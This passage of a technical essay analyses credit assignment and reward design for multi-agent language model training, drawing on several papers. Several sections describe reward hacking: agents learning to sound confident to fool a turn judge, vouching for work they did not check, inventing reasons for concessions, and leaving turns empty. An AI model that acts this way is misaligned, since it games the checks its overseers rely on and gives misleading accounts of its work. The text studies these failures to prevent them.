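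In a team, the resulting loss falls on the partner. If a confident tone raises the judge's estimate from 0.7 to 0.9 without improving the draft, the Drafter keeps the +0.2. The Checker's final turn then loses 0.9, whatever the Checker writes. The Drafter learns to sound confident, even though the dialogue's total is unchanged. To prevent this, each agent's credit has to include the bonuses and reward from all later turns, including its partner's.

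### Empty turns, unexplained concessions and impressive claims

A potential that meets the conditions leaves the best policy unchanged, so it can't remove free-riding or capitulation that the reward itself favours. To discourage such behaviour, developers have to deliberately change the reward. Judges could help, since their scores can reflect parts of a dialogue that the final score leaves out.

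Any competent judge would detect blank messages like those of ReMA's reasoner, but it would have more trouble telling whether an agent that wrote "looks good" had checked the work carefully.

Unexplained concessions are just as easy to see. The negotiator from the section on capitulation earns 0.41 more by giving in than by holding out, so a penalty above 0.41 for conceding without a reason would reverse its preference. But the agent could also avoid the penalty by inventing a reason. Batra and colleagues found that agents often choose a new answer before they explain it, so rewarding the explanation might only produce better excuses. The test that removes the partner's arguments would show whether the agent still gives way without them.

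Manipulation can get worse. Suppose the final grader is exact, so vouching for a draft without checking it earns 0.6 and a real check earns 0.8. Now add a turn judge that gives 0.9 for a confident assurance and 0.6 for an honest report that mentions remaining doubts. If the judge's score has weight $\lambda$, vouching pays better when

$$0.6+0.9\lambda>0.8+0.6\lambda,$$

that is, when $\lambda$ exceeds 2/3. If the Drafter is right 95% of the time and checks never spoil a draft, a check adds only 0.025 to the success rate, and a weight above 0.083 is enough. The final grader can't be fooled in this example, so the turn judge creates a reward for manipulation that didn't exist before.

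*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a similar effect in a system that improved its own agents. One agent's judge score rose after its wording moved closer to the judge's, but its precision in finding defects stayed the same. Kenton and colleagues' maths solver also fooled its judge, even though the judge scored only one visible message. Scoring every turn gives an agent more chances to find what the judge scores highly.

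Using several judges may reduce wrong approvals. *Debate as Reward* (2026) trained a model to propose research ideas. On ideas labelled by experts, a single judge had a precision of 0.906, so about one in eleven of its approvals was wrong. When two analysts debated before an evaluator decided, the evaluator approved no bad ideas in five runs, but it missed more good ones. Earlier panels with loosely defined roles had led to new kinds of exploitation. A fixed set of labelled examples can't show how well a judge will perform once a model has trained against it.

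A judge is harder to mislead when it checks claims against a record. Luo and colleagues' reward in *PROVE* depends on whether the work log arrived, which a reviewer can't change by describing its review more persuasively. Similarly, a judge with access to the Drafter's tool calls could check whether the Drafter opened the two sources it says it confirmed.

Sotopia-RL's goal score gives no such protection. Yu and colleagues mention that a misleading claim may help a negotiator get a better deal, and a judge that credits progress towards the goal would reward it. Asking the judge to score honesty separately would help only with claims it can verify. Developers can look for the remaining problems by replaying a sample of highly scored turns throughout training. If the judge's scores keep rising but the credit measured by replay does not, the agents are learning to get higher scores without taking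 better turns.

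## When all the agents are the same model

In much of cooperative MARL, each agent has its own parameters. In language model teams, one model often plays every role, and only the prompt distinguishes the Drafter from the Checker. Self-play, which trains a model in interaction with copies of itself, saves memory and makes what one role learns available to the others, but the trainer can't change one agent without changing all of them.

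### One update for every role

Let $\pi_\theta(a\mid h,k)$ be the probability that the shared model writes turn $a$ in role $k$, and let $A_t$ be the advantage of turn $t$. The update is a sum over roles:

$$g=\sum_k g_k,\qquad g_k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t:\,i(t)=k}A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t,k)\Big].$$

If the Checker were a separate model, its term $g_C$ would change only the Checker. Here every term moves the same $\theta$. A small step of size $\eta$ along $g_C$ changes the log-probability of a Drafter message $a'$ by about

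$$\eta\; g_C\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid h',\text{Drafter}).$$

This is zero only if the two directions have nothing in common, which is unlikely when both roles use the same phrases and habits.

Suppose each role vouches for unchecked work 10% of the time, and the log-odds of vouching are the sum of a shared part and a part specific to each role. The grader rewards the Checker's vouching, and the update raises the shared part and the Checker's own part by 0.5 each. The Checker's rate rises to 23% and the Drafter's to 15%, although the Drafter received no credit. Counterfactual credit wouldn't prevent this, because it determines how much credit the Checker gets, not which weights that credit changes. Training on the Drafter's own turns counteracts the increase only if vouching lowers the reward there too.

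With a shared reward, the update is still correct despite this spread. The derivation from the first section holds with a single $\theta$, so $g$ is the gradient of the team's expected reward, and a small enough step raises that reward even after counting all the side effects. But anything the reward doesn't measure can get worse, such as whether the Drafter's assurances are true.

Sharing weights between agents may help more early in training than later. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) compared giving a search agent and an answer-writing agent one shared set of trainable add-on weights with giving each its own. The shared version did slightly better at first, then fell behind as the two roles specialized. A compromise is to share most of the model, as in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), where three roles share about 95%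 of the parameters and each has a small set of its own.

Roles can also differ in how much they influence the shared weights. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) splits a shared model's gradient by role, using a loss that averages over the tokens in each message. On coding tasks, where two roles wrote messages of similar length, they contributed nearly equally to the gradient. When lengths differ, the role with shorter messages can have more influence. If the update directions of different tokens are unrelated, a 20-token verdict changes the weights about 4.5 times as much as a 400-token draft with the same advantage.

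### Which average to compare with

If two agents share a reward and each speaks once in every run, their average rewards are identical, so both can use the same baseline. The averages can differ when an agent takes part in only some of the runs.

Take the Drafter whose answers look sound half of the time (and are then right 90% of the time) and doubtful the other half (30%). Suppose it now submits the sound-looking drafts directly and calls the Checker only for the doubtful ones. The Checker checks half of those, which raises their success rate to 65%. The team succeeds 69% of the time overall, but only 47.5% of the time when the Checker takes part:

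| Checker's turn | Success rate | Advantage over the team's average | Advantage over the Checker's own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| agrees | 30% | −0.39 | −0.175 |
| checks | 65% | −0.04 | +0.175 |

Even a real check scores below the team's average, because the Checker sees only the hard cases. The gap between checking and agreeing is 0.35 whichever average is used, so the shared average doesn't change what training favours in the long run. But it adds noise, because each update mostly discourages whatever the Checker happened to write.

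*Dr. MAS* works out how much noise. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are those over the turns where agent $k$ was active, GRPO's common normalization multiplies the mean square of the agent's update by about

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

compared with normalization by the agent's own statistics. For the Checker above, the factor is only 1.4. But suppose the Drafter calls the Checker in one run out of ten, those runs succeed half of the time, and all the others succeed. The factor is then 9.5, and the Checker's rare updates become large enough to destabilize training.

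The remedy in *Dr. MAS* is to use $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ for each agent. It tested this on a solver and a verifier for maths problems and on a three-agent search team, where a verifier decides whether to call a search agent or an answer agent. These are average accuracies over 16 attempts per question:

| Task and model | Weights | Single agent, GRPO | Team, GRPO | Team, Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
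| maths, Qwen3-4B | shared | 55.9 | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| maths, Qwen3-4B | separate | 55.9 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| maths, Qwen3-8B | shared | 56.6 | 57.8 | 62.3 |
| maths, Qwen3-8B | separate | 56.6 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| search, Qwen2.5-3B | shared | 32.5 | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| search, Qwen2.5-3B | separate | 32.5 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| search, Qwen2.5-7B | shared | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| search, Qwen2.5-7B | separate | 42.1 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

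In the last row, the team trained with ordinary GRPO learned never to call the search agent, so an agent can end up idle because its partner stops calling it. The training rule caused this, since the same reward with a different normalization produced the best 7B team. Without this collapse, the paper's headline result, a reported 15.2% relative gain on search, shrinks to about 5%. The ablation used the same setting, so it mostly shows which changes avoid the collapse. Separate means alone raised accuracy from 28.0 to 39.1, separate standard deviations alone to 42.9, and both together to 43.8.

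Computing statistics separately for each agent has two drawbacks. Subtracting an agent's own mean leaves the expected update essentially unchanged, but dividing by its own standard deviation changes how much each role counts, so the sum over roles is no longer exactly the gradient of the team's reward. Also, an agent that seldom acts has few turns to compare. If the Checker is called in one run out of ten, 81% of groups of eight runs contain at most one Checker turn, and a lone turn equals its own average, so its advantage is zero. *Dr. MAS* also doesn't claim to solve credit assignment across agents and turns, and it still gives the same credit to every turn an agent takes in a run.

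### When the copies are opponents

Roles can also differ in the rewards they receive. Suppose the first player wins 70% of games in a zero-sum game, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1. The first role then averages +0.4 and the second −0.4, so the average across both is zero. If zero is the baseline for both roles, the model gets credit for moving first. With a separate baseline for each role, a win counts as +0.6 for the first player and +1.4 for the second.

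Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained each model to play both sides of Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker (a poker game with three cards) and a simple negotiation. They kept a running average of the reward for each role in each game and subtracted this baseline from the player's final result. They also tested training without the baselines, which in a zero-sum game is equivalent to using one average for both roles. The model stopped reasoning before its moves, and its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none. Its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%, whereas with the baselines the score rose from 40% to 47%.

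That is a larger effect than the arithmetic suggests. In the 70% example, separate baselines reduce the mean square of the advantages by only 16%, though the reduction is 64% in a game that the first player wins 90% of the time. Perhaps the early noise pushed the model into short answers before it had learned how much reasoning helped. Chung and colleagues give examples in which the choice of baseline alone determined where training got stuck, which makes this explanation plausible.

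Here, each role's term in the sum follows that role's own reward, and the two rewards always add up to zero, so the update isn't the gradient of any joint score. A small step is therefore no longer guaranteed to improve the total once side effects are counted.

Free-riding on an opponent doesn't work in such a game, because the players share no reward and an idle player loses. Giving in hurts a player for the same reason. Manipulation can still help a player win, and bluffing is part of good poker. Assigning credit across turns also remains a problem, since *SPIRAL* applies a player's final result to all of that player's turns, including any blunders the opponent failed to exploit.

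Training on all three games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%, compared with 39.7% after imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

### MARSHAL: credit by turn and by role

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) extended self-play to a cooperative game. They trained Qwen3-4B on Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker and Mini Hanabi, producing a specialist for each game and a generalist trained on all three. Mini Hanabi, the cooperative game, is a small version of a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and have to give hints. Both players earn 1 point for each card that either plays correctly.

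A turn's credit is the sum of the rewards from that turn to the end of the game, minus the average of such sums for the same role:

$$A^{p}_{k}=\sum_{j\ge k} r^{p}_{j}-\operatorname{mean}(\mathbf R^{p}).$$

Here $r^p_j$ is the reward of player $p$ at turn $j$, and $\mathbf R^p$ collects the sums from all that player's turns in the group. The earlier *DeepSeekMath* normalizes each reward first and then sums them. The order matters when runs differ in length. Suppose again that agreement ends a dialogue at turn 2 with a 60% success rate, while a check extends it to turn 4 with an 80% success rate. If both are equally common, the average reward per turn is 1.4/6 ≈ 0.23. Subtracting this average before summing removes 0.23 for every remaining turn, so agreement gets 0.60 − 0.23 = 0.37 and starting a check gets 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. Summing first subtracts the same number from both, so the check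 still scores 0.2 higher than agreement.

Credit computed this way differs between turns mainly where rewards arrive during the game, as in Hanabi. In Tic-Tac-Toe and Kuhn Poker, the reward for the result arrives at the end, so the sum of rewards from any turn onwards includes all of that reward. The only other differences between turns come from small rewards for valid formatting and short replies, and from a large penalty for invalid moves. The printed objective still divides by the number of turns and tokens, so the biases towards short successes and long failures remain.

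The generalist improved by 28.7% on Leduc Hold'em, a larger poker game that it had never played, and by 22.9% on a harder version of Hanabi. The ablations used the specialists. Where a cell has two scores, the first is for moving first and the second for moving second:

| Training | Tic-Tac-Toe specialist on its own game | Kuhn Poker specialist on Leduc Hold'em | Hanabi specialist on its own game |
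|---|---|---|---|
| full method | 75.3 / 32.1 | 63.9 / 62.1 | 55.6 |
| one credit for the whole run | 74.6 / 24.2 | 32.3 / 31.2 | 53.2 |
| one average for both roles | 82.7 / 31.2 | 35.7 / 21.5 | 52.5 |
| fixed expert opponent | 88.0 / 42.0 | 0 / 0 | – |

Separate averages mattered least in Hanabi, which fits the arithmetic, because the two players earn similar amounts there. The turn-level result is harder to interpret. Without turn-level credit, the Kuhn Poker specialist's score on Leduc Hold'em halved, but its score as first player in Kuhn Poker rose from 79 to 92. Turn-level credit couldn't have identified the decisive bet, because players receive the chips at the end of the game. The small rewards for format and length, or variation between training runs, may explain both changes.

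Yuan and colleagues also put the trained models into two existing multi-agent systems without further training. The generalist raised the average over seven maths and question-answering benchmarks from 72.5 to 76.0 in a competitive debate system and from 79.1 to 82.2 in AutoGen, a cooperative one. The largest gain was 10 points on AIME, which amounts to three problems out of 30. A comparison with a model trained by the *SPIRAL* method is better evidence that the generalist learned something about teamwork. The *SPIRAL* model gained more than the generalist when working alone (3.0 points against 2.1), but only 1.0 point in the debate system. The generalist also ignored its partners' input less often than the original model did.

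The effect of game type was less clear. Specialists in competitive games did best in the competitive debates, but in AutoGen the Kuhn Poker specialist tied with the Hanabi specialist.

### Training everyone or freezing the partner

In self-play both sides keep changing. A trainer can instead update one agent and keep the others fixed, which gives the learner a steadier target but may cause it to overfit to that partner. In the last row of the ablation table, the Tic-Tac-Toe specialist trained against a fixed expert became better at Tic-Tac-Toe but worse at Connect Four. The Kuhn Poker specialist scored exactly zero on every other game, which suggests that it no longer produced usable moves. In *SPIRAL*, a model trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but improved less on reasoning tests than the self-play model. Liu and colleagues also report that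 the self-play model kept winning 50% to 52% of games against its own recent copies. This is weaker evidence of continued learning, since a model that had stopped learning would score about the same.

The argument for training cooperative agents together comes from Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*. In their simplified game, two agents repeatedly choose between contributing an unfinished idea and giving a safe answer of their own. An idea earns less at first ($R_{\text{col}}<R_{\text{ind}}$), but enough ideas unlock a higher reward $R_{\text{syn}}$ for both. If a fixed partner contributes with probability $p$, contributing pays in a two-turn game only when

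$$p\,(R_{\text{syn}}-R_{\text{ind}})\ge R_{\text{ind}}-R_{\text{col}}.$$

With rewards of 1 for synergy, 0.6 for a safe answer and 0.4 for an idea, contributing is worthwhile for an agent only if its partner contributes at least half of the time. If the partner contributes only 40% of the time, the agent learns to work alone and earns 1.2 over the two turns, although each agent would earn 1.4 if both contributed.

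This condition fits a game that needs an idea from both agents, but the paper's text sets the threshold at one idea. With a threshold of one, if the higher reward starts on the next turn, the condition should have $1-p$ in place of $p$, and contributing is worthwhile only when the partner contributes less than half the time. An agent trained with a reliably helpful frozen partner would then learn to free-ride.

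Training both agents makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the game that needs both ideas, if two copies each start out contributing 40% of the time, each would earn a higher reward by working alone, so training would lead them to cooperate even less.

Park and colleagues then trained small language models to debate maths and logic questions. An agent's reward combines a learned verifier's score for its own answer with the average score of everyone's later answers. For example, in a two-turn debate without discounting, a wrong first answer that leads both agents to the right one earns 0.5. Models trained on logic questions also became better at debating maths. Over three turns, accuracy fell from 67.7% to 64.0% for untrained teams and rose from 67.7% to 72.0% for trained ones. On their own, the trained models answered about as well as untrained ones, so the gain came from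 using the discussion. But Park and colleagues compared this training only with no training and with imitation of good debates, so the results don't show how well training one agent against a frozen partner would have worked.

They also tried extra rewards for good discussion. One rewards an agent for adopting a right answer that most of its peers hold and penalizes it for abandoning one. It cut the rate at which agents gave up a right answer that the majority shared from 5.3% to 2.7%. A reward for breaking with a wrong majority reportedly brought a 2.6% improvement, but the printed rates show a slight decline. Rewarding agents for winning others over to a right answer raised the net rate only from 1.5% to 1.6%. The text describes this as a small decline, apparently because it swaps two columns. That reward depends only on the answer being right, so a bogus argument for a right answer would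 earn it too.

A single model can learn to handle disagreement without a team reward. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the model answer a question several times, then show it two of those answers and sample a group of replies. They grade each answer and reply on its own correctness, and compare first answers only with each other and replies only with other replies to the same pair. This makes the comparison between replies fair and prevents any agent from being rewarded for another's success, but it also means that a first answer gets no credit for helping the reply.

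### What freezing removes and what it leaves

According to Zhang, Moonshot AI's Kimi is the clearest public example of a company training the coordinator of an agent team. Moonshot's report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes an orchestrator that splits up a task and hands the parts to as many subagents as it chooses. Moonshot trains only the orchestrator, and the subagents are frozen earlier versions of the model. The trainer treats their output like the result of a tool call. Moonshot says it doesn't train them all together because joint training is unstable and makes it unclear which agent deserves the credit.

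Freezing the partners makes clear which agent the update should change. It also stops the value of a turn from shifting as partners learn, as the value of a check changes when the Drafter improves. While the partners stay frozen, they don't pick up the orchestrator's new habits. In *Learning to Negotiate*, the partner is a frozen copy of the current model, so it picks up new habits when the copy is next refreshed.

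However, freezing the Drafter makes its errors no less random, so they still add noise to the reward. Freezing also doesn't identify which turn deserves the credit. The training rule in *Kimi K2.5* gives every token in a run the same advantage, so a right answer reinforces the orchestrator's useless subtasks along with its good ones.

Moonshot also added two bonuses to the reward, because the orchestrator could otherwise settle into doing all the work alone, much like ReMA's planner. The first bonus rewards creating subagents. On its own, it could lead the orchestrator to create them for no purpose, so the second rewards subtasks that subagents complete. Both bonuses fade to zero during training, so by the end the only reward is for the final result.
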